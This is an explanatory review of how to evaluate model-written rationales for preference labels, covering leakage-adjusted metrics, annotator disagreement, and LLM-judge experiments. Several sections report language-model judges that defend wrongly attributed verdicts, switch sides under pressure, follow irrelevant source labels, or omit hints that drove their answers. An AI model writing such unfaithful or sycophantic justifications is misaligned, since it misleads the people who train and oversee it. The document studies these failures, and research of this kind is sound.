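A positive score means the rationale supports the answer with something b lacks. A score of zero means the rationale adds nothing to b, and a negative score means it points away from the answer.

REV measures usable information, which depends on the model that reads the text. Ordinary mutual information assumes a reader that extracts everything from the pair, so the blind rationale above scored zero. Real readers miss things, so a rationale that points out a miscount can help a limited model even though the error could be found from the responses alone.

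On a set of commonsense questions with good human explanations, Chen and colleagues scored the empty rationales as if they were real. The rationales scored quite high on leakage-adjusted simulatability but low on REV. REV also ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as crowdworkers did: human explanations (0.79), a model told the correct answer (0.78), a model explaining its own answer (0.58) and a model that reasoned before answering (0.56). On the sentence-implication data, the human explanations scored only 0.08 and those of the model told the correct answer 0.01, because most followed a template such as "A implies B".

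REV does not measure whether the answer is right. In one experiment GPT-3 answered 77% of questions correctly and LaMDA, a Google model, only 59%, but LaMDA's rationales had the higher average REV score, 0.99 compared with 0.92. A persuasive defence of a mistaken preference label could also score well.

Preference pairs raise a further problem, because the empty rationale would have to be something like "Response B is a better answer than Response A," which states the label. If g′ assigns B a probability of 99% given that sentence, a rationale can add at most −log 0.99, or about 0.01, so a good rationale and an empty one would both score close to zero.

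### RORA

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, try to make the evaluating model ignore the leak. Their procedure has three stages.

1. They train a small, weak model to predict the label from the rationale alone, and measure how much each word contributes to its predictions. They use a weak model because it is likely to learn shortcuts instead of reasoning. Words with a large average contribution across the dataset count as leaks.
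2. They blank out those words and train another model to fill the gaps to suit a given label. They then produce a version of each rationale for every possible label. "The answer is True" might become "The answer is False", while the facts around it mostly stay the same. The correct label attached to each item does not change.
3. They train an evaluator on all the versions together, with a penalty if it is not equally well suited to each. Since the edited words no longer go with the correct label, the evaluator learns to disregard them.

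In the third stage, the loss sums over the possible labels e, with λ setting the strength of the penalty:

loss = Σₑ [ Lᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Lᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Lᵉ is the ordinary prediction loss on the versions written for label e. The gradient term is zero when rescaling the evaluator's output would not improve it on those versions. The final score compares the evaluator Φ with a baseline Θ that sees only the question:

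RORA = average of ( log p_Φ(y | x, r) − log p_Θ(y | x) )

Jiang and colleagues compared the three measures on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The scales differ, so the numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Rationale | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts written by people | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus "The answer is True" | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
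| Question and answer merged into a statement | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| "The answer is True" alone | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Adding the verdict to the facts barely changes the RORA score, but REV gives the bare verdict its highest score. When Jiang and colleagues turned off all three of RORA's protective stages, it failed too, scoring the bare verdict at 0.673 and the facts at 0.121.

GPT-4's rationales, written with the answer in the prompt, scored 0.283 on RORA, well above the human-written facts. A model that knows the label can therefore still write a substantive rationale. RORA's scores for individual rationales correlated better with human ratings than REV's (0.36 against 0.05), though 0.36 is still modest.

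RORA does not measure whether a rationale is factual or consistent. Its scores also depend on its settings, and a very large λ pushes them all toward zero. The first stage would need changes to handle preference pairs. "Response A is better than Response B" and "Response B is better than Response A" contain the same words, so a weak detector that largely ignores word order would miss the leak. Jiang and colleagues had a related problem with multiple-choice questions, where the options change from one question to the next, and used a detector that also took the question and options as input.

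Nobody appears to have published scores for preference rationales on any of these measures. All three papers tested question answering or sentence implication. Preference pairs have two fixed labels, which makes them most like StrategyQA, the dataset on which REV ranked a bare verdict above real facts.

### A test for what is left

A simpler test can combine the useful parts of all three. It needs a few hundred preference pairs with rationales and an observer model that gives a probability for each label.

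More recent work uses large language models as observers. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that these observers often solve the task themselves and change their predictions little when given explanations. To prevent this, the researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1". A baseline that only named the predicted class then beat every concept-based explanation they tested, and they recommend including such a baseline. For preference pairs, the equivalent is a template such as "Response B is better because it is clearer and more helpful", with the letter set to the labelled winner.

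The test could run as follows.

1. Swap the order of the responses in half the pairs, so that position does not predict the winner.
2. Record the observer's average log loss, in bits, when it predicts the label from the pair alone. Lower is better.
3. Repeat with the pair and the full rationale, and again with the pair and the template.
4. Rewrite the rationales to remove the verdict. Cut any statement of which response won, along with comparative words such as "better", loaded ones such as "only" and "fails to", and stock praise. Keep the statements about what each response contains. Edit the template in the same way.
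5. Record the log loss again with the edited texts.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| What the observer reads | Log loss, in bits |
|---|---|
| Pair alone | 0.88 |
| Pair and full rationale | 0.05 |
| Pair and template | 0.03 |
| Pair and edited rationale | 0.70 |
| Pair and edited template | 0.88 |

The full rationale seems to supply 0.83 bits, but the template, which only states the verdict, supplies 0.85, so the 0.83 bits are no evidence that the rationale gives a reason. With the verdict edited out, the rationale supplies 0.18 bits, which is the part worth examining. Editing the template in the same way should return the loss to its value for the pair alone. If it does not, the editing has left some trace of the verdict.

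Blanking out words instead of rewriting the sentence would probably leave such a trace. In pilot experiments, Jiang and colleagues found that models could exploit the gaps. In English, for example, a blank before the main verb, together with a mismatched tense, often means that the missing word was a negation. Synonyms would not work either, because the observer would understand them. The edited text may read awkwardly, but that should matter little. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), using a language model to make explanations more fluent did not necessarily help the observer, GPT-5-mini, predict a question-answering model's behaviour better. Plain template sentences that quoted the most influential evidence helped it more.

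The number of bits a rationale adds depends on the observer. A strong observer will notice most of what matters in the pair unaided, which leaves the rationale less to add, so anyone reporting that number should name the observer.

Editing the label-conditioned rationale for the Mars pair might give "Response B describes the moons' shape and orbits and dates a discovery. Response A gives a count and two names." An observer that reads both responses learns almost nothing from this. But the text is still selective. It leaves out the miscount, and a less careful observer might lean toward B because of what it includes. To check, the tester can have the same model defend the other response, edit both texts, and see whether the observer's prediction follows the side the model was told to defend. If it does, some of the leftover bits still come from the hint, through the model's choice of which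 facts to mention.

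## What the explaining model does when the label is wrong

A model that argues for whichever response the prompt names as the winner is most harmful when the prompt names the wrong one. How often the label is wrong depends on who labelled the pairs and which pairs the developers kept.

### How often annotators disagree

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, report annotator agreement before and after cleaning. Three to five annotators compared each pair on a six-step scale. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's κ, which penalizes large gaps more than small ones. It is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The raw annotations scored 0.489. The researchers then kept the three closest annotations for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart, which raised κ to 0.843.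 Dropping the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to a tie raised it to 0.878.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a larger successor with 40,476 pairs, reports a κ of 0.890, but also after removing outlying annotations and the most contested pairs. This cleaning can also remove the correct annotation. Suppose four annotators compare the Mars responses. Three skim them and prefer the longer one, B, while the fourth notices the miscount and strongly prefers A. The procedure would discard the fourth annotation as an outlier and keep B as a high-agreement label.

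Other researchers report how often two people pick the same winner. For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), experts relabelled votes from a public website where users compare two models' answers. Experts did the same for *BigCodeArena* (2025), running each program before voting. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyses MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each of 10,461 pairs.

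| Dataset | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Researchers and annotators | about 63% |
| *Chatbot Arena* | Users and experts | 72% to 83% |
| *Chatbot Arena* | Two experts | 79.4% and 89.8% (two sets of votes) |
| *BigCodeArena* | Original voters and each of two experts | 80.4% and 86.0% |
| *BigCodeArena* | Two experts | 83.2% |
| MultiPref | Two experts | 49.9% |

The MultiPref figure is probably low partly because its annotators could call a tie. Jha also examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. On 9.2% of these, about 265 pairs, the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners. Checking for agreement within either group would not have flagged any of those pairs. For them, the response the explaining model has to defend depends on which group was hired.

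Some annotators also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted two scores as conflicting if they were at least 15 points apart. The median annotator in PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations, gave conflicting scores on more than half of these pairs. Some of the changes may have been sensible, since the prompts were not identical.

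Labels can be wrong without a human annotator making a mistake. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 annotated. The corrected ratings favoured a different response in nearly half of the examples. Just and colleagues trained on a two-response version of UltraFeedback, which may have had the bug.

### Mistakes and differences of taste

You can't tell from an agreement rate how many labels are mistakes. Wu reads the 63% agreement on HH-RLHF as a sign that 10% to 15% of its labels are noise. But the same rate is possible with no mistakes at all, if every disagreement is a matter of taste. If they were all mistakes instead, and both sides made mistakes independently and equally often, each side would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

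In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate labeling slips from real differences in preference by reading examples. They found that annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, and sorted samples of these by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% of the sampled MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one model answers in 356 words and another in 53. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Even those cases need not be slips, because two annotators can both see an error and differ on how much it matters.

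The Chatbot Arena paper makes a similar division for its own votes. It attributes the 10% to 20% disagreement between experts mostly to prompts that have no single right answer. Users agreed with experts 5 to 10 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other, and the paper attributes this gap mostly to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

What makes a rationale good depends on whether the label reflects the annotator's taste or a mistake. A model told that either necklace answer won could write a fair explanation, as long as it presented detail or brevity as what this annotator wanted. A fair explanation of the Mars label would have to report that the winning answer is factually wrong, because Mars doesn't have three moons, whatever the annotator prefers. Unfortunately, "more thorough" is the most likely honest reason for a difference of taste, and it is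 also the easiest way to excuse a mistake.

*RLTHF* (2025) gives some evidence that many disputed labels are mistakes. The researchers flipped every label that a reward model disagreed with, 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a summarization dataset. Policies trained by DPO on the flipped labels improved more than policies trained on the originals. The reward model therefore probably corrected more labels than it made wrong, although the result does not show which flips were correct.

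### Reversing the label

The most direct test of an explaining model would use pairs in which the better answer is known. The tester would ask for a rationale twice, once with the correct label and once with the label reversed. Given the reversed label, the model might write that the marked response is actually worse. It might support the label with statements that are true but selective, as in the Mars rationale about orbits and dates. Or it might make false claims, such as that Response B lists the moons correctly or that Response A contains a mistake that isn't there.

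Direct evidence of this kind about preference rationales is thin. Ye and colleagues prompted a model with false hints, but they did it to build training data, not to count objections. Wu's experiment with fifteen language-model judges comes closer. Each judge compared 200 pairs from HH-RLHF, chose a winner and gave a reason. The experimenter then replied in one of three ways:

- The misattribution reply named the response the judge had rejected, in the form "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked the judge to elaborate.
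- The pressure reply acknowledged the judge's real choice but called the other response much better and urged the judge to reconsider.
- The control reply named the real choice and asked for more detail.

Nine of the fifteen judges accepted the misattribution in 1.5% of trials or fewer, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In an earlier pilot, DeepSeek-V3 objected 99 times out of 100. In the remaining case, it had called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive", but after the misattribution it praised the same response because it "directly addresses the user's request for specific information".

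Those low rates are only partly reassuring, because the judge could still see its own verdict and notice the mismatch by rereading. When Wu had the judges first give only their choice, without reasons, four of them accepted the misattribution significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges still caught nearly every misattribution, so some models seem to reread the responses.

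The pattern reversed under pressure. Among the thirteen judges that received this reply in its intended form, the median judge switched sides in 91.4% of trials. A request to explain why Response B won resembles the pressure reply more than the misattribution, since it names a winner and makes no claim about what the model chose earlier. It may be harder to resist, because the model can't see a verdict of its own and the request gives it no obvious way to disagree. But the pressure reply invited the judge to change its mind, while a prompt for a rationale doesn't ask for the model's opinion, so the 91.4% can't be used in place of the missing figure. Wu's models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may object more or less often.

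In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers sampled a choice in a guessing game, wrote it into the conversation, and asked the model to explain it. The explanations matched whichever choice the conversation contained. As a control, the researchers supplied both a choice and a reason, and the model gave the supplied reason. So the same kind of model can report a reason when one is available. Preference labels usually come without reasons, but HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference both asked annotators for short justifications, which a developer could show to the explaining model along with the label.

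*EVADE* (2025) used a task in which one sentence may imply another, contradict it or do neither, and asked several language models for every distinct explanation they could give for each possible label. The models explained nearly every label on nearly every item, far more than the range of labels that people plausibly disagree over, so the researchers added a separate validation step. A preference pair has only two labels, and most responses have some merit, so the wrong label should be at least as easy to defend.

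It is less clear why models go along with a label. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran et al., 2025) found that a model tends to stick with an earlier answer shown as its own, but not with one attributed to another model. In the second case, the model changed its mind 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The models in that study were answering questions, not writing rationales. But if the result carries over, someone else's verdict has little effect on a model by itself, and models go along with a label mostly because they are instructed to explain it.

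People who read these explanations may not catch the errors. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), rationales against an answer to a commonsense question lowered both human and model ratings of its plausibility, even when the answer was correct. Rationales in favour of an answer mostly raised the models' ratings. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reviews other studies in which people found a model's explanation persuasive even though the model's answer was wrong, an effect Ajwani and colleagues call adversarial helpfulness.

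### People who defend choices they did not make

Psychologists have tried this reversal on people since 2005. Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked participants to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other, and asked why they had picked it. According to Wu, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed and confident reasons for choices they had not made. The researchers named the effect choice blindness. It is weaker for moral and political attitudes, where participants noticed between a third and a half of the reversals. Those who missed them still defended positions opposite to their own.

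An older experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) shows that people can invent reasons for a choice even when nothing has been swapped. Shoppers preferred the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position, and they attributed their choice to differences that did not exist.

Wu brought the swap to preference annotation, where participants missed 91% of the substitutions. That figure is easy to misread, because missing a swap is not the same as inventing a reason. Wu sorted the 200 written justifications by which response they drew on:

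| Justification | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Draws on the response the person really chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| Draws on the response shown in its place | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to trace to either | 71 | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly defended the wrong response. In about a third, participants described the response they had originally chosen, as if it were still on the screen. An explaining model has no earlier choice to remember, so it can only give specific praise for the response named in the prompt or generic praise.

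The human findings are open to several objections. Pupil measurements by Grassi and colleagues (2025) suggest that some people who say nothing about a swap have noticed it. Wu acknowledges this possibility but argues that it makes no difference to the training data. Annotation platforms record only which response won, so an annotator who notices a swap and says nothing leaves the same corrupted label. Participants may also trust the experimenter too much to complain. Wu cites research by Marchant and colleagues (2025) in which signs that the experimenter was incompetent affected the results. The justification page in Wu's study showed one response, while professional annotation tools often keep both in view. Language models did most of the sorting in the table, with human checks. The sample was also small, though 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps.

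Johansson, Hall and colleagues later found that swapping a person's choice can change what they prefer afterwards. Participants carried the manipulated face preferences into later choices, and in a 2013 study, reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions.

### How a slip becomes a standard

Training on rationales could do something similar to a model. In the Mars case, the label records only that B beat A, so the explaining model has to supply a reason. It cannot honestly cite the count, so it praises context and detail. If asked for a general rationale, it might write "Response B is better because it is more thorough," which doesn't mention Mars and applies to any pair in which one answer is longer.

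A made-up dataset shows how this can concentrate errors. It has 1,000 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong response, and length is unrelated to correctness. Annotators label 900 pairs correctly and mislabel the other 100, always in favor of the longer response. The longer response is correct in 500 pairs and wins all of them. The mislabeled pairs give it 100 more wins, for a total of 600 to the shorter response's 400.

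Now a model explains every label. On the 900 correct labels, it cites correctness 720 times and style 180 times, praising thoroughness in 100 longer winners and conciseness in 80 shorter ones. On the 100 wrong labels, it cannot truthfully cite correctness, so it cites thoroughness every time. In total, it cites thoroughness 200 times and conciseness 80 times, or about 71% to 29%, a steeper tilt than the 60% to 40% in the labels. The rationales may still help overall, because they explicitly cite correctness 720 times and the labels never do. But all 100 wrong labels now reinforce thoroughness, a criterion that can also be applied to other responses. If the model instead praises the wrong answers as accurate, the rationales teach false statements.

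No experiment has followed a single mislabelled pair through these steps, but there is evidence for some of them. In Just and colleagues' work, policies learned fastest from general criteria and wrote much shorter responses when the rationales praised conciseness. There is no evidence that "more thorough" would transfer less easily than "more concise".

Reward models also drift toward favoring longer responses when labels degrade, even without rationales. The Pearson correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when Wu swapped 30% of the labels, then fell to 0.15 at 50%, where the scores had shrunk toward zero. Wu's figure of 0.39 is a rank correlation, so it isn't directly comparable with these. Rationales that praised length would push in the same direction.

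Developers could easily miss wrong labels, since swapping 10% of them lowered the accuracy of Wu's smaller reward model by only 0.9 points. Which labels were wrong mattered more than how many. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps left most of the signal intact, but swapping the 30% with the smallest gaps removed nearly all of it. The smaller reward model then reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs, close to the 44% it reached when Wu swapped a random half of all the labels. Annotators are also most likely to make mistakes on pairs with small gaps, and an explaining model can most easily find something to praise in either response.

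### When the label points to a real flaw

Developers can reply that the label often carries information the explaining model lacks. In a reversed version of the Mars case, the annotator reads carefully and marks A, while the explaining model alone would have chosen B for its detail. Given the label, the model checks again, finds the miscount, and writes a correct rationale, better than the one it would have written alone. The experts who relabelled BigCodeArena had run the programs, and in many of the pairs they disputed, both programs worked but handled inputs or error messages differently. A model that only reads the code could miss such differences without a label to prompt a closer look.

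Wu found that judges accepted the misattribution more readily when their original preference was weak. Wu counted a preference as weak if the judge had picked the response that the human annotator rejected, so in those trials the experimenter attributed the human's choice to the judge. Some judges may have given in on a close call, as Wu supposes, but others may have reconsidered and found that the human was right.

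*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compared rationales written with and without the correct label by models judging how persuasive an image is. When the model could work out the label on its own, the two versions were about 92% similar in meaning, so a label may change little when the model already agrees with it. The comparison leaves out cases where the label contradicts the model's own judgment, and automatic similarity scores tend to be high for any two texts about the same picture.

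An experiment with planted errors could tell discovery from invention. The tester takes pairs that are equally good, inserts one checkable mistake into one response of each pair, and collects rationales with no label, with the correct label and with the reversed label. A person or program that never sees the label then checks every flaw the rationales mention. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

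| Label shown | Rationale names the planted error | Rationale names a flaw that is not there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 5% |
| Correct | 85% | 5% |
| Reversed | 20% | 40% |

Correct labels raise the share of rationales that name the planted error from 60% to 85%, while reversed labels lower it to 20%. At these rates, if 20% of the labels were wrong, the model would name the error in 72% of rationales (0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 20), which is still better than the 60% without labels, but invented flaws would rise from 5% to 12%. Labels would have to be wrong about 38% of the time before the model named fewer real errors with them than without. Unlike this model, one that only followed the label would name the error no more often with the correct label than with none, and would find flaws in the other response just as confidently when the label was reversed.

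Testing the model with a wrong label only works where somebody can check the answer. For matters of taste, a natural test would use the 265 or so MultiPref pairs on which experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners, since some people preferred each response. A model could reasonably defend either choice by describing a preference, such as wanting more detail. But if it called one response plainly better when shown the experts' label, and the other plainly better when shown the crowdworkers' label, it would be presenting the label as a fact about quality.

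Any such test needs careful controls, because judges are unstable even without a label. Jha's three judges, all open-weight models, reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of MultiPref pairs when Jha swapped the order of the two responses. One of them gave the same preference only 47% of the time when Jha changed just the output format. A model's objection to an expert's label may also reflect a preference closer to the crowdworkers' rather than an error in the label, since all three judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 points.

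## Do reasons written before the verdict explain it better?

Developers who distrust their labels can leave them out of the prompt and have a model write its reasons before it gives a verdict. Those reasons may still have no effect on the verdict, and many developers later use the labels to choose which rationales to keep.

### An analysis, then a verdict

Generative reward models write their reasons before the verdict. In the setup that *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes, the prompt contains the user's request, both responses and detailed instructions. The model compares the responses in words and ends with a verdict, the letter A or B in double brackets. The reward for a response is the log probability that the model gives its letter. *GRAM-R²* (2025) describes training a model jointly to write the rationale and predict the label.

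The order could matter because a language model produces text one piece at a time and computes each piece from everything before it. With x for the prompt and responses, z for the analysis and y for the verdict:

p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The verdict depends on z only if p(y | x, z) changes when z changes, and nothing in the formula guarantees that it does. Here are two invented judges comparing the Mars responses, where A gives the right number of moons and B miscounts them:

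| | Judge that uses its analysis | Judge that ignores its analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses that mention the miscount | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of choosing A after such an analysis | 95% | 65% |
| Chance of choosing A after any other analysis | 20% | 65% |
| Overall chance of choosing A | 65% | 65% |

Both judges give their reasons first, write the same texts and are right equally often, but only the judge that uses its analysis gives reasons that explain its verdict. To tell the two apart, a tester could insert an analysis that names the miscount into each judge's output and let the judge finish. The judge that uses its analysis would then choose A 95% of the time, and the other would stay at 65%.

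A common way of training these judges does not distinguish them either. *S2J* (2025) describes the usual reward for reinforcement learning on preference data as 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. *JURIST* (2026) uses a reward of this type for a judge of computer code, and reports needing no labelled examples of reasoning. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the expected reward is then the probability of the labelled verdict, so judges with the same probability earn the same expected reward, however different their rationales. Each Mars judge would earn 0.65 on average.

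Writing an analysis helps judges choose the labelled winner. Mahan and colleagues tested an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. It matched 52.25% of the labels when it gave only a verdict, and 67.75% when it reasoned first and the researchers took a majority vote over 32 samples. Voting accounted for only 1.6 points of that gain.

On familiar data, training shrank the advantage of reasoning first. Fine-tuned judges that gave only a verdict scored about 73% to 74%, the same as the best judge that reasoned first. On RewardBench, a public benchmark that these judges had not trained on, the reasoning judge led by 81.9% to 78.9%. The lead was much larger after training on mathematics, code and logic. The reasoning judge then scored 87.2% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, and the best verdict-only judge scored 70.8%. So the analysis probably contributes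 something to verdicts on unfamiliar reasoning problems. But these are averages over different models, and they don't show that any particular analysis produced its verdict.

### Influences that the analysis leaves out

A judge may favor one response before it writes any analysis. It can then argue for that response without mentioning what caused the preference.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* reviews two studies of this problem. In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models moved toward (A) on new questions and justified the choice in their step-by-step reasoning without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering. They put a hint about the answer in the prompt and looked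 at cases where it changed the model's answer. The models disclosed the hint in only some of those cases, often fewer than a fifth.

Neither study had models compare two responses, and models have changed since. But the finding still matters for label-blind rationales because leaving out the preference label removes only one hint. The prompt still contains the order, length and formatting of the responses, and any of these can influence a judge's verdict even when its rationale is about accuracy.

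Measurements inside the network suggest that such influences are present before the verdict. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can use a judge's internal activations before the verdict to predict whether the verdict will reverse when the two responses swap places. This worked for all four judges tested, and a classifier trained on one benchmark also worked on another. The result does not show that the judge uses this predictive information to decide.

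*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports that editing a judge's activations in the middle layers of the network changed its verdict, and that the edits helped locate the pathways that carry position and length bias. The result shows that position and length can affect a verdict through pathways that the text need not reveal. It doesn't show that judges decide before they start writing, because "middle" refers to depth in the network, not to a point in the written analysis.

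A third kind of evidence comes from removing the rationale. In *Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge*, Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues (2024) trained a judge to write a rationale before its score, then prompted it to give only the score. Its total score on RewardBench fell from 0.76 to 0.74, and its score on BiGGen Bench, which covers 77 tasks, fell from 0.52 to 0.48. An earlier version of the judge, trained only by imitation, scored 0.69 on RewardBench with or without rationales. Trivedi and colleagues write that without rationales the final judge does significantly worse than the earlier one, but their table shows the final judge scoring higher, 0.74 to 0.69.

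If a judge does almost as well without writing its reasons, most of what decides its verdicts must be available without them. However, a judge can get similar overall scores with and without written reasons while giving different verdicts on individual pairs, and training on rationales may have improved it in ways that persist when it stops writing them. Writing reasons may also matter more for some problems than for others, as the results on reasoning questions suggest.

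### Testing judges with changing source labels

*Faithful or Fabricated?*, by Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, contains the most detailed test of evidence-first judging. They tested whether judges' verdicts and explanations stay the same when only an irrelevant cue changes. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B. Each judge read a document and two summaries of it, then chose the better summary or declared a tie.

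For most of the experiments, one language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases with the same content. Two people who checked 100 of the comparisons called 94 and 92 of them ties. A careful judge should therefore usually answer "Tie", whatever the labels say about who wrote each summary. There were five conditions:

- Blind: the summaries carry no source labels.
- Truth: the first summary carries the label of a language model and the second that of an older, traditional method. (For paraphrase pairs the name is misleading, since a language model wrote both.)
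- Flip: the two source labels change places.
- Placebo: the summaries carry credible badges that give no useful information.
- Reveal-After: the judge gives a verdict under Flip and then sees the Truth labels.

The source labels never indicate which summary won, so the experiment measures susceptibility to a suggestion rather than to an instruction to defend a given side.

Tapwal and colleagues compared three ways of asking a model to judge summaries. The plain prompt requests a verdict and a short explanation. The criteria prompt adds four things to consider: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the locked-evidence protocol, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each summary under the four criteria, quoting the passages that support them, and gives no verdict. It can't edit the notes afterward. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each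 criterion using only the notes, adds up the scores, and names a winner or a tie.

The clearest difference came after the reveal. This is the share of verdicts that changed, in percent:

| Judge | Plain prompt | Criteria prompt | Locked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85 | 80 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78 | 80 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 76 | 76 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 82 | 18 |
| Zephyr-7B | 82 | 80 | 15 |

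With locked evidence, the judges also mostly gave the right answer, a tie, to begin with. They called 82% to 94% of the Blind comparisons ties, and about as many under every other condition. With the plain prompt, they never called a tie, although it allowed ties.

#### Did the judges follow the labels?

The reveal results look like strong evidence that judges follow source labels, but the raw counts are hard to square with that. The next table gives the share of comparisons in which each judge preferred the first summary under the plain prompt, in percent:

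| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 100 | 80 | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47 | 86 | 76 | 68 |
| Mistral-7B | 55 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46 | 75 | 75 | 23 |
| Zephyr-7B | 51 | 100 | 100 | 92 |

All five judges moved toward the first summary under both Truth and Flip, and three gave identical totals. A judge that preferred whichever summary carried the language model's label would have moved toward the first under Truth and the second under Flip. Adding any label seems to have pushed most judges to one side, and even the placebo badges did so for four of the five.

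The paper's main metric hides this. It is the gain over Blind for the verdict that the labels favour, divided by the total gain across all three possible verdicts, with losses counted as zero. For Gemma under Truth, the favoured verdict is the first summary, which rose from 54% to 100%. No other verdict gained, so the metric is 46/46, or 1. Under Flip, the favoured verdict is the second summary, which fell from 46% to 20%, while the first gained 26 points, so the metric is 0/26, or 0.

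Tapwal and colleagues interpret the 1 as maximal anchoring on the labels and the 0 as negligible anchoring, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the same Flip counts as strong anchoring despite incorrect labels. A simpler explanation would also fit both numbers: the judge moved toward the first summary each time. If so, the large shifts toward the labelled verdict under Truth may be weak evidence about whether judges treat the labels as correct.

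Mistral preferred the first summary in all 1,000 comparisons under Truth and all 1,000 under Flip, so the Truth labels alone gave it no reason to change its verdicts. Yet it changed 76% of them in the reveal, when those labels appeared after its answer. It may have been reacting to a correction, as Wu's judges did when an experimenter pressed them to reconsider. None of the five conditions asks a judge to reconsider without new labels, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of a second request.

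#### What the locked notes change

A judge that usually answers "Tie" has fewer one-sided verdicts to reverse, which probably explains part of the protocol's stability. This can't explain all of Gemma's results. Under Flip, Gemma gave a one-sided verdict on only 7.7% of comparisons, but 22% of its verdicts changed after the reveal, so at least 14% of all its verdicts were ties that changed to something else.

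The protocol's success on near-identical summaries also doesn't show whether it can pick a winner when there is one. A protocol that always answered "Tie" would do very well on these paraphrase pairs but be useless for labelling preferences. Judges almost always preferred a language model's summaries to those of older extractive systems, which copy sentences from the document, but the paper doesn't say which prompt the judges used for that comparison.

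The judge can see the source labels while it writes the locked notes, too, because the printed prompt shows them next to the summaries. So the protocol tests whether writing quoted evidence first limits the influence of a visible cue. That might be more useful than a test of blind judging, since developers can't remove every cue, but the labels could still bias the notes. The protocol also asks for quotations and numerical scores, which the other prompts don't, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement comes from the order of writing.

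#### Long and confident summaries

In a further experiment, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. This moved 4% to 11% of the judges' verdicts toward the padded summary under the plain prompt, 9% to 14% under the criteria prompt, and at most 2% with locked evidence. The share of explanations that matched the cue was 30% to 55% under the plain prompt, 48% to 70% under the criteria prompt, and 15% to 26% with locked evidence. The three conditions ranked similarly when the researchers instead rewrote one summary in a more assertive tone with the same facts.

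A list of criteria may make a judge easier to mislead, since padding can pass for completeness and an assertive tone for fluency. Tapwal and colleagues suggest something similar about tone. But the criteria prompt doesn't test whether reasoning first is harmful. The paper describes it as structured reasoning, with the judge writing notes and scores before deciding, whereas in the printed version the verdict comes first, followed by an explanation of two to four sentences. If the judges received that version, they gave their verdict before explaining it under both the criteria prompt and the plain prompt, and the prompts differed only in the four criteria.

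#### Changes in the wording

The results about the explanations themselves are the weakest. When a judge's verdict stayed the same under different labels, the researchers measured how far its explanation had moved from the Blind version, using the formula

drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

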